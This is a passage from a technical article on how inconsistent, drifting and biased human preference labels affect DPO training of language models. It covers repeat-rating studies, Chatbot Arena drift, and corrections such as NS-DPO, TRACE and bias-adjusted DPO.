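
The PluriHarms rate has a different problem. The 673 comparisons come from seven pairs of prompts, and in four of those pairs one prompt was more harmful than the other. An annotator who rates the more harmful request 20 points higher isn't being inconsistent. The other three pairs are a fairer test, because their prompts asked for the same thing in different words. Annotators rated the two prompts in these pairs within 15 points of each other 70.8% of the time, and more than 30 points apart 16.7% of the time. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version of the same request.

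### Four kinds of response

Ghafouri and colleagues examined the exact repeats in PRISM to find out what the inconsistent ratings meant. They found 44 cases in which a person's ratings of the same response to the same prompt differed by at least 15 points, and sorted them into four categories.

| Category | What lies behind the rating | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The annotator has no preference but has to answer | "Hello", answered with an ordinary greeting: 10, 50 and 100 | 25 (57%) |
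| Constructed preference | The annotator forms a preference on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral answer on whether Kanye is a good role model: 87 and 54 | 14 (32%) |
| Measurement artefact | The annotator misreads the task, or the question is faulty | A response that only repeats the prompt: 47 and 1 | 4 (9%) |
| Genuine preference | The annotator has a real attitude, though perhaps not a settled one | Agreement that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person: 63 and 85 | 1 (2%) |

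The 57% is a share of these 44 cases, which the researchers selected for being inconsistent, so it doesn't show how common non-attitudes are among all ratings. The selection also makes genuine preferences look rare, since someone with a settled view would seldom give two ratings 15 points apart.

The idea of a non-attitude comes from the political scientist Philip Converse. In 1964 he reported that people's answers to the same political questions, asked months apart, often barely correlated. Many seemed to have answered without having an opinion. With a constructed preference, the annotator has something to judge but more than one reasonable way to judge it. For example, the same annotator can find the neutral answer about Kanye balanced one day and evasive another.

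Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the categories call for different remedies, so a better statistical model, for instance one that gives each annotator their own error rate, wouldn't be enough. Collecting more labels helps to measure a weak preference but not one that doesn't exist, and a confusing question has to be rewritten.

The sorting depends on judgment. The researchers report that every inconsistent rating of generic content, such as greetings, was a non-attitude, but this mostly follows from how they defined non-attitudes, which was partly by whether the content gives any basis for a preference.

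Ratings also depend on both what an annotator prefers and how she uses the scale. Someone who rates a friendly greeting 50 one day and 100 the next might prefer it to a rude reply on both days, and DPO only requires data on which of two responses she prefers.

### Does inconsistency have a direction?

Annotators' inconsistency in PluriHarms does not seem to cancel out, as random inconsistency would across enough annotators. The more consistent half of annotators rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful, on average, than the less consistent half. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. They conclude that unstable judgments make the pooled verdict more lenient.

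The scale could explain some of this. An annotator who gives almost everything a score near 100 has little room to be inconsistent by 15 points. Removing annotators at random would also flip some close majorities. The steadier annotators may not be more accurate, since an annotator can be consistently overcautious. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a trained model.

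The inconsistencies persisted among annotators who passed attention checks, so inattention probably doesn't fully explain them. Demographic, ideological and psychological traits predicted almost none of them, which would make it hard for a developer to screen out inconsistent people in advance.

### Choosing between the same two responses again

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) studies labels closer to the kind DPO uses. People compared two answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. One answer drew on stored information about the person and the other didn't. Ten participants came back three days later and judged the same pairs without seeing their earlier choices.

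Participants preferred the same answer both times in 51 of 75 comparisons (68.0%). The rate was 73.9% (34 of 46) when they had first called the answer "much better" and 58.6% (17 of 29) when they had called it "slightly better". The other 24 comparisons weren't all reversals, because participants could also switch to "about the same".

An agreement rate of 68% sounds low, but a fairly strong preference can produce it. If an annotator has an 80% chance of choosing response A each time, her two answers will match with probability

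0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68

So the retest is compatible with preferences that stayed the same over the three days, with annotators making the random errors that the Bradley–Terry model allows. The same calculation, still ignoring ties, gives about a 71% chance for the "slightly better" choices and about 85% for the "much better" choices. All of these figures are rough because they come from only ten people.

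Other repeat studies asked for different kinds of judgment. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were and later saw some pairs again in reverse order. They gave exactly the same rating in 16 of 24 cases for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning.

Over longer gaps, the stability of a judgment may depend on how much interpretation it takes. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), one expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven roles, such as "negotiation" or "return". The expert did this three times, at intervals of five weeks to ten months. Agreement on where segments began was moderate to good (a Cohen's κ of 0.47 to 0.73, where 0 is chance). Agreement on the segments' roles was only 0.17 to 0.29, even though the expert had invented the scheme. One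 expert reading ancient myths can't represent annotators in general, but judging whether an answer is "helpful" also takes interpretation.

In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), fifty people recruited online chose the better of two AI responses and then explained their choice. Four times per person, the explanation page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants failed to notice 91% of the 200 swaps. One participant, who had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the rejected answer as "specific and accurate".

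Wu takes this as evidence that annotators construct their preferences when asked. The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because it measured whether people noticed a swap, not whether they would choose the same response again. The page showed only one response, so some participants may have forgotten the wording, and some of their explanations still matched the response they had originally chosen. The experiment does show that people can fluently explain a choice they never made, which is a reason to distrust written justifications like those in *HelpSteer2-Preference*.

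### Why pooled labels are steadier than people

Preferences look far more stable when researchers combine many judgments. In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked people to compare versions of a chatbot's answer that differed only in whether an advertisement appeared before the answer, early in it, late in it or after it. They collected 18,576 judgments on 258 conversations, with and without a label marking the advertisement as sponsored.

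To test stability, the researchers randomly split the conversations into halves and used a version of the Bradley–Terry model to score the four positions separately in each half. For overall preference, the reliability between the two sets of scores was 0.975 with the sponsorship label and 0.966 without it, where 1 is perfect agreement.

Single judgments were much harder to predict. The best model Ai and colleagues tested, a small Qwen model they had trained on these labels with DPO, had to predict whether an annotator would choose one version, the other or a tie. Across all the questions annotators answered, it was correct for 50.5% of judgments with the sponsorship label and 55.8% without it. Some of the unpredictability may come from stable disagreement between people, so it doesn't measure inconsistency directly.

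A group's majority preference can stay stable even when its members answer inconsistently, because averaging cancels out the random part of each answer and leaves the preference they share. Suppose every annotator has a 55% chance of choosing one response over another on each occasion. An annotator who judges the pair twice will give the same answer only 50.5% of the time. But if two groups of 1,000 annotators judge the pair, the majority in both groups will choose the same response more than 99% of the time.

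Averaging over one person's judgments can reveal stable habits. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studied four annotators who judged how pairs of sentences were related and explained each answer. A classifier identified the annotator from a single annotation 57.3% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. With the average of 50 annotations by the same person, it was right 96.4% of the time. This shows that annotators' habits persist across items, but it doesn't show whether they persist over years.

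None of this shows that pooled labels are valid, meaning that they measure what developers want to measure. A random split puts annotators with the same biases, guidelines and working conditions in both halves. If they all favour confident answers, both halves will show that bias. An annotator who takes "helpful" to mean "informative", when the developer meant "emotionally supportive", can also give the same answer every time.

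A split of this kind also cannot detect drift, because both halves come from the same period. Even highly reproducible preferences may hold only under the conditions in which researchers collected them. In Ai and colleagues' benchmark, people liked an advertisement best late in the answer when it was unmarked, and after the answer when it was labelled as sponsored.

Using a language model as the annotator doesn't remove inconsistency either. Ai and colleagues showed eight leading models each pair of responses in both orders. On average, the models' preferences changed with the order in 31% of cases, and even the most consistent model's changed in 24%.

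### Harsher verdicts on models that hadn't changed

Drift requires a lasting change in a particular direction. Son and colleagues built drift into their own datasets, so their experiments can't show whether it happens among real annotators. The best evidence from real people is in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026).

The study started from a common complaint that a chatbot has got worse since its launch. Sometimes the developer has changed the model. To rule out such changes, the study used only Chatbot Arena votes between two models that stay fixed, either dated versions that vendors promise not to alter or models with public weights. That left 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024. Voters didn't know which models they were judging and could choose either answer, a tie or "both are bad".

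For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The average share was 17.1%. Fourteen pairs had many votes in both years, and the share rose in all fourteen. Overall, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3% in these pairs, with an average of 5.3 months between the earlier and later votes.

The rise also appears in narrower comparisons:

| Votes compared, always on the same pair of models | Rise in "both are bad", points a month |
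|---|---|
| All votes | 1.71 |
| Votes by the same voter over time | 1.90 |
| Repeat votes by the same voter on the same two models | 2.30 |
| First votes by new voters, by month of arrival | 1.25 |
| Easy, single-turn prompts in English | 1.30 |
| Models whose answers stayed the same length | 1.16 |

The last row is included in case a vendor changed how it ran a supposedly fixed model, for instance by giving it new hidden instructions. The rise continued between changes to Arena's web page, so those changes don't explain it. Nearly all models also shared the rise. Of 18 models that voters judged often, 17 had a significant rise, and subtracting the monthly change on other models' pairs reduced the average rise from 1.40 points to 0.19.

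Harder prompts are the most plausible alternative explanation. People who learn what chatbots can do may ask more of them, and that would affect all the models at once. When Chen, Zheng and Zhu adjusted for each prompt's language, length and difficulty, the rise shrank only to 1.57 points. But the public log contains no prompt text, so they had to rely on broad tags, such as whether a prompt needed problem solving, and two prompts with the same tags can still differ a lot in difficulty. They also treated each network address as one voter, though several people may share an address. Even so, the rise held up in so many comparisons that voters probably did become harder to please.

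Annotators' preferences between the two answers changed much less. Over seven and a half months in 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner had no trend (the 95% confidence interval allows for a change of about 2 points in either direction), while the share of "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points. The stronger model's share had fallen during 2023, but the votes from that year were few and covered a small set of early models.

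Chen, Zheng and Zhu explain the difference with a simple model of a vote. A voter perceives the quality of the two answers as q₁ and q₂, and rejects both if

max(q₁, q₂) < r

where r is the lowest quality the voter will accept. If r rises, voters reject more pairs, but the comparison between q₁ and q₂ stays the same. Voters might instead be noticing more flaws, which would lower both q₁ and q₂. The votes can't show which of these happened.

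DPO learns only from the difference between two responses' rewards, so if an annotator becomes stricter and scores both responses lower by the same amount, the label stays the same on average. Becoming stricter in this way isn't preference drift, because it doesn't change which response the annotator prefers.

A change in annotators' strictness could still affect a DPO model by changing which pairs enter the dataset. For example, under Wang and colleagues' rule for discarding pairs with no valid response, stricter annotators would remove more pairs. Systems that learn from ratings of single responses, such as the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings OpenAI used in April 2025, are more exposed because the standard for a thumbs-down may change from year to year.

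The flat trend also doesn't prove that tastes stayed the same. Chen, Zheng and Zhu tracked how often the stronger model won across all pairs combined. If voters came to prefer shorter answers, some strong models would lose votes and others would gain them, so the overall win rate might not change. To detect such a shift, researchers would have to compare how strongly votes from different dates favoured particular attributes, such as length or agreement with the user.

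The same people could also judge the same response pairs at regular intervals. A dataset that accompanies *HorizonBench* (2026) has a similar design. It contains 83,024 ratings, and participants rated the same 52 items in each of seven surveys. Using this method with response pairs would show whether a person's preferences keep shifting in one direction or go back and forth.

### What could make preferences drift

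Turnover is the best-measured of the proposed causes. In the Arena data, people who arrived later were harsher from their first vote, so turnover contributed to the rise. It can't be the only cause, because returning voters became harsher too. These findings concern volunteers' standards and may not carry over to paid annotators choosing between responses.

One comparison gives a hint about whether paid annotators' preferences change over time. Wu's participants agreed with the original HH-RLHF labels, which other people had supplied several years earlier, only 56.1% of the time. When Anthropic built the dataset, researchers and annotators had agreed 63% of the time. The lower figure might reflect different people, a later date or ordinary inconsistency, and the comparison can't separate these causes.

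Revised guidelines may cause drift. This is a reasonable conjecture, but Arena's votes can't test it because its voters are members of the public, not contractors following a developer's instructions. Annotators respond to small changes in what they read. A sponsorship label changed where they wanted an advertisement, and rewording a harmful request changed how some of them rated it. A new guideline could therefore shift many labels on the day it takes effect, without changing anyone's preferences. A developer could measure this by having the same annotators label one set of pairs under both versions of the guidelines.

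Chen, Zheng and Zhu attribute the harsher votes to exposure to better AI. In their account, people judge an answer against what they have come to expect from chatbots, so an unchanged model seems to get worse. But they didn't measure which other AI systems each voter had used. The average strength of the models on Arena also rose at an almost constant rate, so its effect can't be separated from that of anything else that grew over those months. They tested whether meeting a strong model made a voter harsher in the next vote, and it didn't. This counts against a quick contrast effect but is compatible with a slow change in expectations.

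Reading a lot of AI-written text might also change which style people like. They could come to expect headings and bullet points, or tire of them. The Arena analysis tests neither possibility.

Some annotators also use AI to do the work. Shvets cites a 2023 estimate by Veselovsky and colleagues that 33–46% of the crowd workers in one study had used language models for writing tasks. The estimate does not cover how often workers use AI when choosing between responses, or how much this changes their labels.

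Labels could change considerably if annotators hand comparisons to a model whose preferences differ from people's. Ai and colleagues calculated preference scores for four advertisement positions, where equal liking would give each position 0.25. When advertisements carried the sponsorship label, the position after the answer scored 0.364 based on human judgments and 0.846 based on Claude Opus 4.6's. If more annotators handed such comparisons to a model each year, the labels would move towards the model's preference, and a developer could mistake this for a change in what people want.

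## What does preference drift do to a model trained by DPO?

Suppose a developer collects the same number of labels every week for 100 weeks. For the first 80 weeks, annotators choose a heavily commented function over a plain one 80% of the time. Their preference then drifts, and for the last 20 weeks they choose the commented function only 30% of the time. Over the whole dataset, the share of comparisons that the commented function wins is

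0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 30% = 70%

DPO does not use the dates, so it fits a reward gap of 0.85 in favour of comments, whereas the current annotators' choices imply an equal gap in favour of the plain function.

The Bradley–Terry model can only treat conflicting labels as random errors. But outdated labels all favour the old preference, so enough of them can reverse the reward gap instead of just shrinking it. DPO then learns the old preference and treats the new labels as errors.

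The damage from preference drift depends on when the labels were collected. On a fast-growing platform, most labels are recent. In the Chatbot Arena log that Chen and colleagues analysed, 92% of the votes on unchanged models came in 2024, which was less than half of the period. DPO trained on that log would mostly learn recent preferences, even without a correction for drift. A dataset that grew steadily, or that a developer assembled from older datasets, lacks this protection.

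### Giving old labels less weight

Non-stationary DPO (NS-DPO), which Son and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025, reduces the weight of older labels. It starts from a version of the Bradley–Terry model in which rewards can change over time:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ at time t) = σ(r(x, y₁, t) − r(x, y₂, t))

The goal is to learn the reward at the current time, T. NS-DPO doesn't try to model how the reward changed along the way. It keeps DPO's loss for each pair and multiplies it by a weight that depends on the label's age:

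loss = −γ^(T − t − 1) × log σ(implicit reward gap)

The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, and as it approaches 1 the loss becomes that of ordinary DPO. With γ = 0.95 and T = 101, the newest label (t = 100) has a weight of 1, a label from t = 51 has a weight of 0.95^49 (about 0.08), and one from t = 1 has a weight of 0.95^99 (about 0.006).

The table applies this to the commented function. The last column gives the optimum at β = 0.1 for a reference policy that writes the two functions equally often.

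| Method | Weight on the last 20 weeks | Predicted preference for comments | Commented functions in the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 20% | 70% | 99.98% |
| NS-DPO, γ = 0.95 | 65% | 48% | 29% |
| NS-DPO, γ = 0.9 | 88% | 36% | 0.3% |
| DPO on the last 20 weeks only | 100% | 30% | 0.02% |

At γ = 0.95, the old labels still have over a third of the weight. If the preference had changed only 13 weeks before the end, they would have more than half. With a smaller γ, the model adapts to recent changes faster but makes less use of the data. If the preference hasn't changed, 100 weeks of labels weighted with γ = 0.95 estimate it about as precisely as 39 equally weighted weeks. With γ = 0.9, they estimate it about as precisely as 19.

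### What the guarantee requires

Son and colleagues prove an upper limit on NS-DPO's expected regret, which is the average reward of the best policy at time T minus that of the trained policy. Without constants and logarithmic factors, the limit is

d × √B × n^(−1/4)

Here d is the number of features the policy uses, n is the number of labels, and B is the drift budget, a cap on the total distance the ideal policy's parameters move over the whole period. If B stays the same, halving the limit takes 16 times as many labels. For standard offline methods that assume a fixed reward, the corresponding limit shrinks with n^(−1/2), so halving it takes four times as many labels.

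The proof allows preferences to change suddenly or gradually, but it requires a lot of the data and the developer:

- The developer must know the drift budget in advance, because the proof uses it to set γ.
- Every time step must have some labels, and no step can have vastly more than another. Arena's log, with so few votes from 2023, fits this poorly.
- The reference policy must produce varied enough responses to reveal the effect of every feature.
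- The policy must be log-linear, which means that each response has fixed features and training only changes how much each feature counts. Fine-tuning a language model usually changes the features as well.

The guarantee is also weak against constant drift. If preferences keep changing at a steady rate, the drift budget grows with the dataset, so adding more years of labels doesn't shrink the limit.

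### Tests on simulated drift

For their main experiments, Son and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a chat model from Meta, on datasets to which they had added preference drift. Each dataset had 100 time steps, and they measured reward accuracy on new pairs with labels from step 101.

One dataset used survey questions about global issues. The researchers sampled labels from Americans' answers for the first third of the time steps, then gradually shifted to answers from people in Germany, Japan or Brazil, which they used for the last third. They kept only answers whose popularity differed by at least 20 percentage points between the United States and the other country.

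In the other datasets, reward models supplied the labels. With UltraFeedback, the researchers switched from one reward model to another at step 51, 66 or 81, and varied the share of pairs on which the two models disagreed from 50% to 100%. With HH-RLHF, they moved from a helpfulness score to a safety score, either abruptly or gradually.

| Simulated drift | Result |
|---|---|
| Gradual, from American opinion to German, Japanese or Brazilian | NS-DPO above 60%, DPO and IPO about 55% |
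| Abrupt, between reward models | NS-DPO ahead by up to 20 points |
| Gradual, from helpfulness to safety | NS-DPO ahead of DPO by over 10 points |
| None (UltraFeedback) | NS-DPO and DPO about equal |

The 20-point gaps appeared when the two reward models disagreed on most pairs and the switch came late. If they disagreed on every pair and the switch came at step 81, only 20% of the training labels matched the preferences in the test, and DPO learned the other 80%. Much of the gap therefore comes from DPO's poor performance. On UltraFeedback, the researchers claim only that NS-DPO stayed above 50%, the accuracy of guessing. When the reward models disagreed on 70% of the pairs or fewer, NS-DPO and DPO performed about the same.

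An accuracy just above 60% on the survey data is better than it looks, because opinion within a country is divided and the researchers sampled labels in proportion to that split. Even a perfect model of German opinion would therefore get some labels wrong.

The control without drift is important because developers often won't know whether preferences have changed. Son and colleagues conclude that NS-DPO does no harm when preferences haven't changed, but one dataset of 10,000 pairs is too little evidence for such a general conclusion. Discounting labels that are still valid wastes information, and the harm could become visible with less data or a smaller γ.

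Reward accuracy may also miss some of the old preference. Before preference training, Son and colleagues fine-tuned the model on all the chosen responses in the dataset, without giving older ones less weight. The reference policy could therefore have already learned the old preference, and a model with high reward accuracy could still write mostly in the old style. The researchers didn't report which preferences appeared in newly generated responses.

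### What real dates would add

Son and colleagues assigned the UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF pairs to time steps at random, so only the preferences changed over time. In a real dataset, the prompts and responses change too. Chen and colleagues estimate that a typical model on Arena in August 2024 would score about 78% against a typical one from May 2023, where 50% means they are evenly matched. Discounting old Arena votes would therefore also shift training towards better responses. Pan and colleagues found that DPO works better when the chosen responses are of higher quality, so NS-DPO could help on such data even if nobody's preferences had changed.

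Developers would also have to choose γ without knowing when preferences changed. For the abrupt switches on HH-RLHF, Son and colleagues calculated γ from the date of the switch. Their formula gives about 0.76 for a switch at step 81, which leaves the older labels with only 0.4% of the total weight. For UltraFeedback, they used 0.95 for every switch date. The exact value may not matter much when there are plenty of current labels. In a smaller synthetic test, where preferences were steady for the last 34 of 100 steps, accuracy stayed above 80% for any γ from 0.5 to 0.97.

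Developers know when some changes happened, such as a revision of the guidelines or a switch to a new contractor. Discarding earlier labels or giving them less weight is easier to justify in these cases, although developers would still need to check that the new labels are better.

### Sliding windows and time stamps

The simplest alternative to a gradual discount is a sliding window, which keeps the most recent labels and discards the rest. Son and colleagues compared the two in a synthetic test with 16 possible responses and 20 comparisons at each time step. NS-DPO and the sliding window reached similar accuracy, and both beat DPO. NS-DPO needed fewer training steps and was less sensitive to its discount rate than the sliding window was to its length. A window of 33 time steps worked well because it covered almost exactly the final period in which preferences were steady. Longer windows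 included conflicting labels, and the model learned more slowly with a window of 10 time steps. The researchers didn't test sliding windows on a language model.

Adding the time step to the prompt made no meaningful difference to ordinary DPO on the survey data. In principle, DPO could learn a different preference for each date if every pair included its date, which would preserve the old labels without mixing them with the new. But the test used step 101, which never appeared in training, so the model had to infer that preferences at step 101 should resemble those at step 100 more than those at step 1.

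Models also struggle to connect real dates with real changes in opinion. *ChronoCulture* (2026) compares models' predictions with survey answers from two periods. Where opinion had shifted at least moderately, the predictions for both periods were usually closer to the answers from just one of them. The predictions matched the correct periods more often when the shift was larger, but still in a minority of cases. The comparison tests what existing models know about the past, so it doesn't show how well they would learn from dated preference labels.

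### Training again on new labels

Developers could train a model on the old labels first and then run DPO again on the new ones. If they use the result of the first stage as the reference policy for the second, the old preference doesn't disappear. Let r₁ be the reward that the old labels imply and r₂ the reward that the new labels imply. The first stage's optimal policy is proportional to π₀ e^(r₁/β). Starting from there, the second stage's optimum is proportional to

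π₀ e^(r₁/β) × e^(r₂/β) = π₀ e^((r₁ + r₂)/β)

The second stage adds the new reward to the old one instead of replacing it. In the example, the first 80 weeks' labels imply a reward gap of 1.39 in favour of comments, and the last 20 weeks' labels imply a gap of 0.85 against them. The sum is 0.54 in favour, so the model would still prefer comments even after fully fitting the new labels. Using the original reference policy in the second stage would avoid this at the optimum.

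In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in two stages this way. In one experiment, they used the helpfulness and harmlessness subsets of HH-RLHF, in both orders. They measured the average implicit reward gap on each subset, always relative to the original model.

The reported results allow a rough check of the formula. Training on harmlessness alone produced a gap of 0.925 on harmlessness pairs and −0.508 on helpfulness pairs. Training on helpfulness alone produced a gap of 0.731 on helpfulness pairs and −0.362 on harmlessness pairs. Adding the two gaps for each type of pair gives a prediction for training on both together.

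| Order of training | Pairs tested | Predicted gap | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, then helpfulness | Harmlessness | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| Harmlessness, then helpfulness | Helpfulness | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| Helpfulness, then harmlessness | Helpfulness | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Helpfulness, then harmlessness | Harmlessness | 0.56 | 0.61 |

The measured gaps are all slightly higher than predicted. In both orders, the model learned the second preference less well than if it had trained on that preference alone (0.28 instead of 0.73 for helpfulness, and 0.61 instead of 0.93 for harmlessness).

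This experiment didn't involve drift, because developers want a model to be both helpful and harmless. The two subsets shared fewer than 1% of their prompts, and no pair had opposite labels in the two. On other datasets, the second stage damaged the first preference less or not at all. On PKU-SafeRLHF, for example, reward accuracy on harmlessness stayed at about 96% after training on helpfulness.

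Most research on training in stages treats forgetting as the problem. In continual alignment, a model learns from a sequence of preference datasets and should still perform well on the earlier ones. *COPR* (2023) keeps 1% of the earlier data and mixes it into each new round of training. According to *COPR* (2024), learning new preferences directly can make a model forget old ones and begin producing harmful outputs. *LifeAlign* (2025) aims to learn new preferences without losing values from earlier tasks.

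NS-DPO has nearly the opposite aim, which is to reduce the influence of old preferences. Developers will often want to keep some old preferences and discard others. They might drop an outdated liking for comments but keep a four-year-old preference against code that steals passwords. A label's age doesn't distinguish these cases, and NS-DPO gives both labels the same low weight. *Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of continual learning, says that alignment methods must reweight competing preferences instead of treating everything from the past as equally reusable. To do so, a developer needs to know which old preferences still apply.

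### Relabelling the old pairs

Annotators could judge the old pairs again, which would show directly which preferences had changed. But *The Realignment Problem* (Sen Sharma, Sanyal and colleagues, 2025) describes large-scale relabelling as prohibitively expensive. A later version of the paper adds that revised guidelines can be ambiguous and that annotators' interpretations of them can drift.

Their alternative, TRACE, uses a language model to check each response in the old pairs against a new written policy. What happens next depends on which responses comply:

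- If only the rejected response complies, TRACE reverses the label and trains with a DPO-style loss.
- If neither complies, it lowers the probability of both, or trains towards a corrected response from the checking model.
- If the chosen response complies, it keeps the model's behaviour on that response close to what it was before.

TRACE also gives more weight to pairs whose updates move the model further towards the new policy. Sen Sharma and colleagues tested it on Qwen, Gemma and Llama models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using PKU-SafeRLHF and a synthetic benchmark. They report that the models adopted the new policies without losing general abilities.

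Unlike NS-DPO, TRACE can distinguish the password-stealing code from the comments, because it checks the content of each response. But it only works for changes that someone can write down as rules. If both functions comply with the policy and annotators have come to prefer the plain one, TRACE keeps the old behaviour. Its results also depend on the checking model, whose mistakes could be as systematic as those of human annotators.

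### When the newest labels are worse

Son and colleagues judged methods by how well they predicted the newest labels. This is a sensible test of whether a method can follow drift, but it doesn't show whether following it is a good idea. If they had run the HH-RLHF experiment in reverse, with preferences shifting from safety to helpfulness, a method that followed the drift would have moved the model away from safety and still scored well.

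Discounting older preferences can also make a model favour the worse of the two functions. Suppose the commented function crashes on an empty list, and annotators chose it 30% of the time for the first 80 weeks and 80% for the last 20, perhaps because the developer had given them less time for each pair. DPO would predict a 40% preference for the crashing function and favour the correct one, while NS-DPO with γ = 0.95 would predict 62% and favour the one that crashes. Discounting would do similar harm if annotators handed more of their work each year to a language model with different preferences.

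Recent labels are sometimes more accurate, for example when new facts have emerged or a developer has given annotators better tools. For matters of taste, the current preference may be what a developer wants. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) explicitly assumes that models should reflect contemporary opinion. It finds that GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 match the most recent wave of survey answers better than earlier waves. The study suggests that feedback from contemporary annotators is partly responsible, but recent opinions are also easier to find online, and the comparison can't separate the two effects.

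Later research has measured real changes in people's choices, though without applying NS-DPO to them. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked 404 people to choose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Each person made 60 choices per session, in three to five sessions over up to two weeks. The researchers trained a small Bradley–Terry network, adapted from DPO, on each person's choices in one session and tested it on later sessions.

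For the 153 participants with the least stable choices, predictions tended to get worse as the number of choices between the training and test data grew. This trend was significant for three of the four training sessions and weaker among the other participants. NS-DPO should reduce this kind of decay. But participants who became tired and chose more randomly in later sessions would produce the same trend even if their preferences hadn't changed. Giving their latest choices the most weight, as NS-DPO does, would then favour their least careful answers.

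Keswani and colleagues found a similar ambiguity among more stable participants, many of whom relied on fewer facts about the patients as the sessions went on. These participants might have been saving effort or have worked out what mattered to them. The researchers suggest reweighting labels when a change is legitimate and using noise-resistant training when it is random. However, they found it hard to tell which kind of change an individual was showing, even after several sessions, because the person's choices didn't include their reasons.

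## Can the labels alone show which part of a preference is bias?

Imagine two worlds in which annotators compare a function that has a comment on every line with the same function without comments. In one world, the comments improve the function by 1 unit of reward, and the annotators are unbiased. In the other, the comments add nothing, but every annotator is biased towards them by 1 unit. The chance of choosing the commented version is σ(1), or 73%, in both worlds.

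Pairs that also differ in other ways don't help, because annotators in both worlds add the same 1 to any response with comments. Repeat judgments don't help either, since annotators in both worlds would give the same answer twice 61% of the time. Any mixture, such as a true value of 0.4 and a bias of 0.6, would also produce the same votes. So a developer can't work out which world the labels came from, however many they collect. In both worlds, DPO pushes the model strongly towards comments, which is a serious mistake if comments aren't useful.

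### Giving the bias its own parameter

Bias-adjusted DPO (BA-DPO) is the correction that Ferrara and colleagues designed their experiments to test. The developer first declares an attribute that annotators may favour for the wrong reasons, such as length or the name in a signature. BA-DPO then puts annotator k's bias parameter for that attribute, θₖ, into the DPO loss:

loss = −log σ(implicit reward gap + θₖ × d)

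Here d is 1 if only the chosen response has the attribute, −1 if only the rejected response has it, and 0 if both or neither do. The added term doesn't involve the normalising constant Z(x), so DPO's derivation still holds. When every θₖ is zero, the loss is the ordinary DPO loss.

The new term changes how much the model learns from each vote. Suppose 73 of 100 votes go to the commented function. At the start of training, ordinary DPO gives every vote a weight of 0.5, so the 73 votes outweigh the 27 and the model moves towards comments. If θ is 1, the bias parameter accounts for most votes in favour of comments, so each of those votes gets a weight of 0.27, while each vote for the plain function gets 0.73. The 73 small updates and the 27 large ones cancel out, and the model's use of comments does not change.

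Training fits the bias parameters and the language model to the same votes. On a pair that differs only in the attribute, the log-odds that annotator k chooses the response with the attribute are

a + θₖ

where a is the implicit reward that the model itself gives to the attribute. The votes determine this sum for each annotator, but not how it divides.

An annotator who chooses the commented function 80% of the time has log-odds of 1.39, and one who chooses it 60% of the time has log-odds of 0.41. If a is 0, both are biased towards comments, by 1.39 and 0.41. If a is 1.39, the first is unbiased and the second is biased against comments by 0.98. Both explanations predict every vote equally well, and in both the annotators' biases differ by 0.98.

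Ferrara and colleagues prove this in general. The votes determine the difference between any two annotators' biases if the annotators are linked, directly or through a chain of others, by shared comparisons in which only one side has the attribute. But raising a by any amount and lowering every θₖ by the same amount changes no prediction, so the votes don't determine the common level of the biases.

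This doesn't help with training, because the common level is the part a language model can learn, and it determines how often the model should produce the attribute.

### Two ways to set the level

One option is to keep the reference policy's rate, which means setting a to zero. Ferrara and colleagues do this by starting from the reference policy with every bias parameter at zero and giving those parameters a much higher learning rate than the language model's. The bias parameters then fit most of the annotators' shared bias before the language model changes much.

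The loss doesn't favour this outcome, so it depends on the training settings. When the researchers raised the learning rate of a small adapter fourfold, BA-DPO removed 72% of the shift towards woman-coded names instead of 93%, and 55% of the shift towards black-coded names instead of 84%. It removed less because the model learned some of the preference before the bias parameters could. The estimated gender-name bias barely changed.

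BA-DPO also works less well when annotators share no bias parameter. With a separate parameter for each of the 227 annotators in MultiPref, it removed only 17% of the length that DPO had added, because each parameter was trained on one person's votes and moved too slowly. Ferrara and colleagues' main versions therefore use either one bias for everyone or a shared bias plus a deviation for each annotator.

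The other option is to choose a target rate. If the model produces the attribute at rate p and the developer wants rate t, the reward for the attribute has to change by

β × [log(t / (1 − t)) − log(p / (1 − p))]

After ordinary DPO, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave woman-coded names a probability of 96.7%. Lowering this to 50% at β = 0.1 requires a change of −0.34.

Ferrara and colleagues tested this correction on the 0.5-billion-parameter models that DPO had already biased. They had each model answer new prompts, paired versions of its answers that differed only in the name, and trained it on them with a fixed bias term and no annotators. The calculated correction wasn't quite enough, because training stopped too early. After the researchers adjusted for that, the average probability was 50% for woman-coded names and 47% for black-coded names, down from 96% and 99%. Users could still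 see a skew in one of the three runs, where 69% of the generated signatures had a black woman's name even though the probabilities were close to balanced.

Both options require a judgement about what the rate ought to be. An even split is a plausible target for the names in a signature, but answer length has no obvious target. Keeping the reference policy's rate is not neutral. Ferrara and colleagues call that rate "an accident of pretraining", and a reference policy that already favours long answers will go on favouring them. A developer who thinks headings make answers easier to read could reasonably count part of the annotators' preference for them as quality, and the votes are as consistent with that view as with any other.

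### How much bias the corrections removed

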